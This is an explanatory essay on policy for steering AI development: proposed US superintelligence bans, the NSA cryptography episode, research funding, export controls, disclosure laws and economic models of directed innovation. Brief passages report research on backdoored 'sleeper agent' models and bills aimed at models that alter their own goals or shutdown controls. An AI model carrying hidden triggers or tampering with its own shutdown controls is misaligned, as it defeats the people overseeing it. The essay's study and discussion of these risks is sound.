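Neither house had passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" as the next step. It would target recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and he suggested that some Republicans might support it.

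Representative Ro Khanna of California had announced a bill along those lines. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) described the plan on 29 September, after Khanna had shared a summary with CNBC. The bill would ban recursive self-improvement and any model that, without human involvement, alters its main goals or the controls that contain it or shut it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity. That agency would license the training and release of frontier models and place independent auditors inside every frontier lab. Employees who disabled a kill switch or logging system would face criminal penalties.

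Sanders also tried to restrict computing power, an input to AI research. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, which referred it to a committee. The bill would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. A shortage of computing power would slow most AI research, whether risky or not, so the bill would affect the rate of innovation more than its direction, although it would favour methods that need less computation.

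British lawmakers have a bill of their own to ban superintelligence, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Some supporters of regulation think the Sanders–Casar bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, wants an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country acting alone. Casar told reporters that some people in the tech industry also object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to help the State Department seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would start at once.

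### Telling banned research from permitted research

The Sanders–Casar bill determines which projects are banned with a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". A critical article, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, including inside a company. That would settle the question the EU left open about internal models, at least for systems with these traits.

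The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A model that writes good software can write the software that trains other models, so a regulator can't ban this capacity without also banning ordinary programming assistants. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems that frontier labs now develop.

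"Greatly accelerate" also needs a measurement, and the result depends on who is using the model. Suppose a company's research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on programming, and a model makes the programming four times as fast. The project now takes 60 + 10 = 70 days, so research runs about 1.4 times as fast. At a company that spends 80 of the 100 days on programming, the same model cuts the project to 20 + 20 = 40 days, so research runs 2.5 times as fast. If the legal limit were a doubling, the model would be illegal only at the second company.

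Reason reports that in November 2026 the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A regulator would need this sort of evidence, but the estimate covers a whole company over several months and would be hard to use against any single model or experiment.

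Other traits on the list raise different problems:

**Help with weapons.** A model has this trait if it can "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This is probably the easiest trait to measure, because testers can compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. A model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it is harder to classify. The EU's Code of Practice lets a company reduce such a risk with safeguards, but a ban on the capacity itself might not allow this, since someone may find a way around the refusals.

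**Deceiving humans.** A ban on developing, possessing or funding systems that can deceive humans would, read literally, cover almost any fluent language model, which can write a convincing lie on request, and any program that plays poker, which has to bluff. It would also cover safety research that builds deceptive models on purpose, and the foundations that fund it. For example, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to behave badly on a hidden cue and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

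**Modifying its own functions** could mean that a model rewrites its own parameters, or just that an agent edits the instruction file it reads each morning. Only the first sounds like a step towards superintelligence, but the second can also matter if the file contains the agent's safety rules.

**Hacking.** A model that can get round restrictions and break into a computer can also find the flaw that a defender needs to fix.

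All of these are dual-use abilities, and the regulator would see most of them only after training. A developer can describe its planned compute, data and goals in advance, but it can't reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. A company could therefore follow an approved plan, discover in testing that its model has a banned trait, and already possess an illegal system. A severe enough penalty for possession would give the company a reason not to test thoroughly. The sponsors' summary does make the new agency responsible for supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect some systems to develop them. But a removal scheme only works if developers can report such a discovery without being prosecuted.

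Khanna's proposed ban on models that change their own shutdown controls is easier to apply, because an auditor with access to a lab's logs could find out whether a model had done that. But his proposed ban on recursive self-improvement has the same problem as the precursor list. Models already help people build their successors, and Stan's account of Khanna's summary gives no threshold at which such help becomes self-improvement.

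A regulator could write a clearer ban by naming specific acts, such as letting a model start a training run for its successor without human approval. It could also define capability limits by named tests and protect developers who report that they have crossed a limit. Such a rule would miss dangers that its drafters hadn't thought of. The phrase "could lead to" is presumably meant to cover those, but it leaves researchers unable to tell in advance whether a project is lawful, and cautious ones would probably avoid a good deal of permitted work.

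### The request to pause cryptography research

In 2026 the Trump administration asked AI labs to pause one line of research, without using any law, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Encryption protects online banking and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not done so, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all the labs paused the work.

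The New York Times had attributed the request to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The Times reported that the agency wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The NSA has since pushed back on these reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). No text of a request is public, so outsiders can't check how firm it was or what it covered.

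The companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that researchers at both companies, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause and defended testing a model's code-breaking ability before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

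They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner who had argued a day earlier against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about publishing a discovery but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of labs, and that a pause by legitimate researchers would not stop an adversary.

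Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses. The labs would also rather not have officials direct their research, but neither interest makes the argument wrong. Its weakest assumption is that adversaries would learn to break encryption anyway. If doing so takes an enormous amount of computing power, few organisations can do it, and a pause might delay adversaries considerably. Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the labs' work, according to VandeHei. If it did, the research could give China an attack it would not otherwise have had.

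But time helps defenders only if they know they need it. The labs' findings prompted the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies had expected, and to urge a faster move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If the labs had avoided the subject, the warning would probably have come later. This supports doing the research and restricting who sees the results, at least until most systems have moved. It is weaker evidence on whether a lab should take the next step and use the computing power needed to turn a weakness into a working attack.

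The NSA's public call for faster migration also steers innovation by creating demand for post-quantum products, and anyone can read and dispute it. A private request is quicker and avoids a public explanation that might help attackers. But it comes with no published criteria or appeal, and a lab may find it hard to refuse officials who have other power over its products. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, American developers already face something like prior approval, under rules they can't read in advance. The episode has a precedent in the 1970s, when the NSA and academic cryptographers clashed over publication.

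### Public money for chosen kinds of AI

Governments also steer by paying for research. The table shows five programmes, with sums as the governments or agencies announced them.

| Programme | What it favours | Announced money |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US, November 2025) | AI for scientific discovery, using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers | $320 million in December 2025; a further call for $293 million in March 2026 |
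| Alignment Project (UK, July 2025) | Methods for making AI systems behave as people intend | £27 million by February 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI (UK, 2024) | Mathematical guarantees that an AI system will act safely in a given setting | £59 million |
| Strategy for AI in science (EU, October 2025) | Scientists' access to computing power, and training in AI | Up to €600 million for computing; €58 million for research and doctoral networks |
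| AI Plus (China, August 2025) | Use of AI in science, industry, public services and daily life | No single budget; a separate state-backed AI fund has about 60 billion yuan |

The Genesis Mission selects AI projects by subject. President Trump's executive order required the Department of Energy to identify at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and the department published 26 in February 2026. Teams from laboratories, universities and companies compete to work on them. The programme pushes AI towards scientific tools and away from, say, advertising, but does little to favour one way of building AI over another.

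The two British programmes are much more specific. The Alignment Project, run by the government's AI Security Institute, offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research in fields from computer science to economics, and chose 60 projects in eight countries in its first round. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also partners. Companies whose models need this research therefore supply money and computing power, which makes the fund a little less independent of them.

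Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that gives its programme directors wide freedom to choose a goal and fund the people they think can reach it. The programme's original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", software that checks an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and a written definition of safety, and allows only those it can prove meet the definition. Companies would have little reason to pay for this unless customers or the law required such proof, which is a good argument for public funding. But the programme relies on one agency's choice of a single approach, which may not work for systems whose surroundings are hard to describe mathematically.

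China's AI Plus policy steers AI innovation mostly through adoption targets. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local governments and state-owned companies have reason to buy products that help them meet these targets, so the policy rewards developers who make AI cheap and easy to install more than laboratories working on theoretical problems.

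Private spending is much larger than any of these programmes. In February 2026, one company, Amazon, told investors that it expected to make about $200 billion of capital investments that year, mostly in data centres, or nearly $550 million a day. At that rate, Amazon would spend the equivalent of the two Genesis Mission sums in a little over a day, the two British programmes together in about five hours, and China's 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in about two weeks.

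The comparison exaggerates the gap, since Amazon's money buys buildings and chips that also run ordinary websites, while a grant mostly pays researchers. It is fairer to compare the grant with what private companies spend on the same subject. Rivals can use a published safety method too, so a company will tend to spend too little on such work. A few million pounds can then pay for a large share of a neglected field, although getting scientists to change subject is expensive. The same money would make no visible difference to how fast chatbots improve.

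### China's draft export controls

Export controls steer innovation by limiting where developers can sell their work. The best-known example, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, affects how Chinese companies build their models. On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access to it through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

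The list is still a draft, but until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

These rules would favour online services run from China over private installations abroad. A Chinese company with a restricted model would need no export licence to let a German manufacturer send questions to its servers in China. It would need permission to install the model on the manufacturer's own machines, which the manufacturer might prefer in order to protect its trade secrets. The rules may also favour publishing models openly, which would suit China's many open-source developers, but that depends on how simple the simplified licence is. Because Chinese companies have a large home market, the draft would probably affect how they sell their models more than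 which models they build.

### Why disclosure laws steer weakly

California and New York have taken a lighter approach, with laws that mainly require large developers to explain what they do about risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

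Both laws leave companies to choose their own safety methods and decide what level of risk is too high. A developer complies by publishing a framework and following it, whether it relies on filters or redesigns its training to make dangerous behaviour less likely. Companies have a slight incentive to promise little, since a modest plan is easier to keep. New York's law defines large developers by annual revenue, so a company can't escape the duties by choosing a different technique.

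The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Under the EU's rules, a model provider with a turnover of €500 million risks a fine of €15 million, or 3%.

Disclosure can still have some effect on research. Once frameworks are public, customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them, and a company whose framework is clearly less thorough may spend more on testing. Officials could learn from incident reports which kinds of failure are common, and a legislature could then write a more specific rule. California's law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could favour research in the public interest, but the state must fund it first.

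Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors come to agree on what makes a good safety test, developers will have a reason to adopt it, so the audits would favour particular methods even if the law names none.

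## Arguments for and against choosing a direction for AI

Any regulation of AI favours some kinds of AI over others, even a rule about audits. People who want governments to steer AI deliberately usually want it to be safer, to be better for workers, or to serve the public rather than a few large companies. These aims rest on different premises, so someone can accept the argument for one and reject the others.

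### Safety

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, and applied it to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned it into advice for governments and funders: delay or halt technologies that raise a risk, and speed up those that reduce it. The argument runs roughly like this:

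1. The order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do.
2. If people can build a dangerous technology, somebody eventually will, so a ban mostly buys time.
3. Governments can sometimes tell which technologies reduce a risk, and can make them arrive sooner.
4. So governments should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper, defends these premises at more length in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. On the first, he points out that European ships reached the Americas before vaccines existed, and that vaccines could have come first, sparing the New World its pandemics. On the second, he reviews a long list of bans and finds that none worked completely. They work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority decides.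 Nuclear weapons meet the first condition. Frontier AI does too, for now, but it fails the second because a great many people want it.

Going slowly also gives governments time to write laws and researchers time to find remedies, as *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) notes. But Sandberg prefers to speed up protective technologies, partly because funding a new field meets less resistance than closing an old one. A useful project also needs only one willing funder to start, whereas a ban can fail if a single party defects. His clearest example is post-quantum encryption, which researchers began to build years before any quantum computer could break existing codes.

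AI safety is a harder case, because research meant to make a model safe often also makes it more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to teach models what people want, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns relative speed. Suppose developers will build a dangerous system in 8 years and researchers will learn to control it in 10. A project that brings control forward by 4 years and the dangerous system by 1 puts control a year ahead (year 6 against year 7). A project that brings both forward by 3 years leaves control two years late, and everyone has less time to prepare. So spillover defeats a project's purpose only when it is large, but nobody can measure it well for a real project. Funders can reduce the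 problem by choosing work that adds little to a model's abilities, such as protecting its weights from theft. Sandberg suggests better screening of DNA orders to catch people trying to make a pathogen, which guards against one misuse of AI without changing AI itself. He concedes that his approach suits general-purpose technologies poorly, because their effects are hard to predict.

Bostrom has since moved towards favouring speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that safety researchers make only moderate progress until they have the actual system, which they can then probe and use to help with the work. He assumes that progress is then very fast for some weeks or months and fairly fast for perhaps a year, with diminishing returns after that. For many settings of his model, the best policy is to reach the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment,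 which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This is still steering, but it relies mostly on one well-timed pause, which somebody must be able to maintain while rivals catch up. Allan Dafoe, another co-author of the 2022 paper and now at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that a group which adopts a more powerful technology eventually forces others to follow or lose their resources. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work into military programmes or letting faster chips accumulate so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. His rates of safety progress are also assumptions. If today's models resemble the eventual system closely enough, safety work done now is worth more than he assumes.

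A different objection applies to slowing science as a whole. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that large organisations do most of the defending and that small groups get each new capability some years later. If capabilities grow by a fraction g each year and the lag is T years, large organisations are (1 + g)^T times as capable as small groups. With a ten-year lag, that ratio is 1.34 at 3% growth and 1.79 at 6%, so faster science helps the defenders. The paper also considers AI that gives small groups a share of the capabilities only large organisations had. If the share is a half, the ratios fall to about 1.15 and 1.28, so faster science still helps the defenders, but much less. None of this is an argument against speeding up protective technology in particular.

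### Work

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. They sort technologies into five types:

| Type | Example | Effect on workers' skills |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Unclear: faster work, but its price may fall |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
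| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Negative: the installer's skill loses its value |
| Expertise-levelling | A device that lets a medical technician read blood oxygen | Mixed: newcomers gain, specialists may lose |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which someone must learn to plan and install | Positive |

Only technology that creates new tasks for workers counts as clearly pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, workers' share of income falls. In US manufacturing, that share fell from 74% of value added in 1981 to 46% in 2016, a decline Acemoglu and colleagues link to automation.

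Supporters of steering AI argue that companies automate too much. Suppose a firm produces output worth 100 and pays 60 in wages, because its workers have skills it can't easily replace. A new tool cuts output to 95 and wages to 45. The economy loses 5, but profits rise from 40 to 50, so the managers buy the tool. Developers build what such firms will buy, and start-ups build what large AI companies might acquire. The field's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed people at everything, also encourages automation.

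American tax law also tilts firms toward automation by taxing labour more heavily than equipment and software. Say a worker costs 95 before tax and a program that does the same job costs 100. If tax adds 25% to the worker and 5% to the program, the firm pays 118.75 for the worker or 105 for the program, so it chooses the program although the worker costs society less. With a 15% tax on both, the worker would cost 109.25 and the program 115, and the firm would keep the worker. Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxing spending on hiring and training people at the same marginal rate as spending on equipment or software. They also want research grants for tools that collaborate with people, stricter merger control, a say for workers in how firms use AI, and some legal protection for people whose work trains the systems that might replace them.

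In *WTF is pro worker AI*, Gans objects to how the term is defined. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill lowers what existing experts can charge for it. But education does that too. Literate people did very well when few others could read, yet nobody concludes that universal schooling is bad for workers. Gans has also argued, with the economists Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, that automating one person's task can expand what others are able to do.

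Ride-hailing apps removed the need to know a city's streets, and between 2000 and 2018 the average earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% to 55% of the average for the whole economy. The apps also opened the job to almost any adult with a car and a phone. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call the apps pro-worker, but acknowledge that the new drivers vastly outnumber the existing ones.

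Gans also doubts that anyone can predict which type a tool will turn out to be, and some of their own examples support him. They like an assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks, but not the app Amazon uses to direct, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Yet they guess that the technology is much the same, so a subsidy based on the type of software could pay for both.

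The two sides agree more on policy than on definitions. Acemoglu and colleagues say that a technology can be desirable without being pro-worker, and they want looser licensing rules so that nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) can do more of what doctors do, which is the kind of levelling Gans defends. Gans dismisses their proposals as a "laundry list" with no clear link to a market failure. That seems unfair to the tax proposal, which addresses a clearly distorted price and doesn't require officials to judge which tools are good for workers. But it would tax software that helps a worker at the same higher rate as software that replaces one.

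The bigger worry is that the case for collaborative AI depends partly on AI being unreliable. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that automation needs nearly flawless performance, whereas a collaborator can be useful despite mistakes, so today's AI suits collaboration. As AI becomes more reliable, more firms will be able to do without the human collaborator. The case for keeping that person would then rest more on the social value of work and less on productivity. Acemoglu and colleagues think general AI is distant and advise preparing for several futures.

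### Public purpose

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, is more concerned with who controls the technology. In an April 2024 Project Syndicate essay, she and her co-author Gernone argued that regulation such as the EU's AI Act is needed but isn't enough. They wrote that companies, governments and universities struggle over which design becomes dominant, and that large companies are now winning. They expect those companies to use their position as gatekeepers to take value from artists, producers and users. *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good* (Gulf News, 2025) includes her further point that even a free model needs computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

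She wants governments to invest in AI alongside companies and attach conditions to the money: clear goals, high labour and environmental standards, openness, and a share of the profits. Her models are the internet and GPS. The US defence research agency helped design the internet as a neutral carrier, so anyone could build on it without permission. The US government deliberately degraded the public GPS signal until the Clinton administration made the system more useful to civilians, and many new products followed. The British think tank IPPR makes a similar appeal to European governments in *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026).

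The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, objects in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* that officials can't foresee which lines of research will pay off. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, said in 1964 that it was "a solution seeking a problem". Percy Spencer got the idea for the microwave oven when a candy bar melted beside a radar component. The gene-editing tool CRISPR grew out of curiosity about repeated DNA sequences in bacteria. EIG also expects regulatory capture, with large AI firms writing the rules to suit themselves.

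In February 2025, Mazzucato replied to this sort of charge by saying that she wants to create incentives and conditions that steer markets, not manage technology from the top down. The history of the internet partly supports her. Its public designers did not predict online shopping or video calls, but they chose to make it open, which let other people find the uses. EIG accepts that government was pivotal to the internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but separates research grants from attempts to manage how a technology affects the market. For example, an official can award a grant for basic biology without guessing how many jobs it will create.

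EIG's examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Maiman couldn't foresee the uses of the laser either, so the example is a reason to doubt anybody's forecast, including a company's. Markets have many forecasters, who lose their own money when they are wrong. That is a reason for a government to fund many approaches and stop funding the ones that fail, though Acemoglu and colleagues are unsure that American politics could tolerate many failures. The internet and GPS, cited in favor of steering, are successes chosen after the fact. A fair test would also count failures, such as American nuclear regulation that narrowed the choice of reactors. Conditions on public funding also work only on companies that need the money. A start-up might accept profit-sharing in return for public computing power, but Amazon has little reason to.

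### A subsidy for AI that assists nurses

Health care is a good test of these arguments because the US government paid 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that its insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, could set payments for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools. For example, Medicare could pay a clinic a small extra fee when a nurse practitioner uses an AI diagnostic assistant.

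Medicare's payment rates may create a market failure of the kind Gans asks for. In an invented example, Medicare pays $100 for a doctor's visit that costs the clinic $90, and $70 for a nurse practitioner's visit that costs $65, including $10 for the AI tool. The clinic keeps $10 from the doctor's visit and $5 from the nurse practitioner's, so it books the doctor, although the nurse practitioner's visit uses $25 less in resources. If Medicare paid an extra $8 for the nurse practitioner's visit, the clinic would keep $13 from it, and Medicare would pay $78 instead of $100. This is a good deal only if patients do equally well, which someone would have to test.

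The safety objection to this subsidy is weak. Some of the money would reach the companies whose models run the tool, and a model that reasons better about disease may also reason better about pathogens. But the sums would be tiny compared with what those companies already spend, so the subsidy would have almost no effect on dangerous capabilities. For the same reason, it can't be justified as a contribution to AI safety.

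Subsidising the AI assistant for nurses would help some workers and hurt others. Measuring blood oxygen once took someone to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result, until a clip-on sensor let a medical technician do the whole job. The nurse's assistant would work in the same way, so it is ambiguous under Acemoglu and colleagues' definition. Nurses would gain, but some doctors would lose business, and the American Medical Association has resisted a wider role for nurse practitioners for decades. A rule that paid only for tools that assist and never automate would make little sense, because this tool would assist nurses by automating part of a doctor's work. The subsidy also would not stop a hospital from using the software to monitor nurses or from training a replacement on records of their decisions. Conditions like Mazzucato's could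 protect nurses by letting them overrule the tool and barring the hospital from using their records to build a substitute without their agreement.

The foresight objection is the strongest. If officials draw up a list of approved tools, they will favour the products that exist when they write it, and vendors will lobby to stay on it. Payments under a 2009 law helped raise the share of American hospitals with electronic records from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade, but this does not show whether the hospitals bought good systems. As a partial remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues propose that public investment in general use prize competitions instead of detailed specifications. Medicare could pay for a measured result, such as fewer missed cases of sepsis, whatever the software and whoever makes it. Officials would still have to choose the result, and clinics would neglect whatever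 it left out.

With those changes, the subsidy looks defensible to me as a trial with an end date, but weak as a permanent programme. Medicare can't avoid influencing whether clinics use the tool, because paying nothing for it favours clinics that don't.

### Values and knowledge

Some of these disputes would survive complete agreement on the facts. Bostrom's paper has a simple example. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises their life expectancy whenever

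(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But the sum counts only people who are already alive, a restriction Bostrom adopts deliberately, leaving the wider view for later work. Someone who also counts future generations has far more to lose, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that on such a view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Two people could both put the risk at 20% and still disagree about whether to launch.

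Automating jobs raises a similar question about whose losses count. When AT&T introduced mechanical switching, many telephone operators lost their jobs, and those who found new ones tended to earn less. Later cohorts of young women found other work without lasting harm. EIG is glad that the government didn't stop the change, but would have preferred direct help for the displaced operators. Someone who gives more weight to those operators could accept these facts and still wish the change had happened more slowly.

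Other disagreements are about what governments can know: how fast safety research improves, whether firms automate more than is efficient, and whether officials choose better than investors. Evidence can narrow these disagreements, and they matter less for some policies. For example, a government can equalise taxes on labour and software without forecasting anything. People who cite the microwave oven to argue that innovation is hard to predict therefore have no reason to oppose this policy on that ground.

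How much policymakers should know before acting also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Congress can cancel a subsidy for nurses' software that turns out to be useless, even if vendors object. A dangerous AI system may be impossible to recall once it has spread. Policymakers can therefore consistently require good evidence before subsidising a particular product and accept much weaker evidence for a safety measure, provided the measure is easy to undo, as Collingridge would have advised.

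## What economic models predict

Economic models can't settle the factual disputes about steering AI, but they make it easier to see what the disputes depend on. When two models imply different policies, a reader can usually find the assumption that explains the difference.

### A push that can end

In the theory of directed technical change, researchers work where the reward is largest. The reward depends on the price of what a technology produces, the size of its market, and how good the technology already is, since new ideas build on old ones. A leading technology therefore tends to attract more research and stay ahead.

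Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous (2012) applied the theory to climate change in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. In their model, firms combine a clean input and a dirty one, such as electricity from wind and from coal, and a fixed number of scientists choose which to improve. If research is equally hard on both, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

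(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

A_c and A_d are the productivities of clean and dirty technology, and α is the share of production costs spent on machines, about a third. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty inputs when their relative price changes.

Suppose ε is 4, so the exponent is 2, and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. Clean research then earns a quarter of what dirty research earns, so all the scientists work on dirty technology and the gap widens. A subsidy that more than quadruples the reward for clean research moves them to clean technology. If they improve it by 7% a year, it catches up in about ten years. After that, clean research pays better without the subsidy, and the government can end it. If the government waits until clean technology is only a quarter as productive, it has to multiply the reward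 by more than sixteen for about twenty years.

The best policy in the model also taxes pollution. The tax addresses the damage that dirty production does today, while the subsidy corrects for scientists ignoring the value of their discoveries to later scientists. A tax alone could also shift scientists toward clean research, but it would have to be higher and would reduce output more.

All of this requires the clean and dirty inputs to be good substitutes. If ε is below 1, buyers need both inputs, research on the lagging technology is more profitable, and scientists return to dirty research once clean technology is ahead. If ε is between 1 and 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 here, research stays clean after the subsidy ends, but growth from clean technology also raises demand for the dirty input, so pollution keeps rising unless the government keeps acting. If ε is 1.5 or above, a temporary intervention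 is enough, provided it starts before the environment is too close to collapse. How strongly inventors actually respond to fuel prices has to be estimated from data.

The 2012 paper is not about AI, but the equivalent for AI would be a safer design and a riskier one that customers could use for the same jobs. If customers treat them as interchangeable, a few years of support might establish the safer design permanently. If the riskier design can do things that the safer one can't, the government would probably have to keep intervening.

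### Two paths and an unknown harm

In the climate model, everyone knows which technology is dirty. Nobody knows at the start whether a new technology is harmful, and Gans's 2025 model in the *Journal of Public Economics* includes this uncertainty.

The model has two technologies, A and B, and a range of industries that could use either. A suits the industries at one end of the range perfectly and those at the other end not at all, and B is the reverse. A fixed number of scientists divide themselves between the two technologies. The more scientists work on a technology, the more likely it is to improve by one step in quality, worth Δ, although each extra scientist raises that likelihood by less than the one before. In each of two rounds, scientists do their research and then firms choose which technology to use. Scientists can charge only for the latest improvement, because the previous version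 becomes free.

Each path has the same probability, μ, of being harmful, and μ is at most a half. A harmful path costs outsiders δ for each unit of use, however good the technology has become. Scientists and firms ignore this cost. They also can't find it in a laboratory, because harm shows up only in use. If I is the share of industries that used a path in the first round, and no harm appeared, the probability that the path is harmful falls to

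μ′ = μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + (1 − μ)]

If μ = 0.4, then 40 out of 100 technologies like this one are harmful. If every industry uses them, all 40 show harm, so a technology that shows none is certainly safe and μ′ is 0. If only half the industries use them, 20 of the 40 show harm. Of the 80 technologies that show none, 20 are harmful, so μ′ is 0.25. If no industry uses them, μ′ stays at 0.4.

Suppose each step is worth Δ = 1 and the harm is δ = 1.5. Trying a technology after its first step makes sense because the expected harm, 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, is less than the benefit of 1. If it then proves harmful, society should drop it, since its net value is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But if scientists improve it by another step, its net value is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and society should keep it.

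Without regulation, firms keep using the harmful technology after one step, and scientists crowd onto whichever path is ahead.

### Why the harmful path may deserve more research

In Gans's model, it is sometimes better to put more research into the leading path. Suppose, for example, that only A advanced in the first round, so every industry used it and its harm came to light. B hasn't advanced, nobody has used it, and it still has a 40% chance of being harmful.

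If only A advances in the second round, it is worth 0.5 to an industry that it suits perfectly. Suitability is spread evenly from zero to full across industries, so A is worth 0.25 on average. If only B advances, it has taken one step and carries an expected harm of 0.6, so it is worth at most 0.4 and 0.2 on average. An advance in A is therefore worth more than one in B, even though A is the path with the proven harm.

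The result depends on how likely people think B is to cause harm. If the chance is 20%, an advance in B is worth 0.35 on average, and most scientists should work on B. This changes when the chance of harm reaches (δ − Δ)/δ, or one in three.

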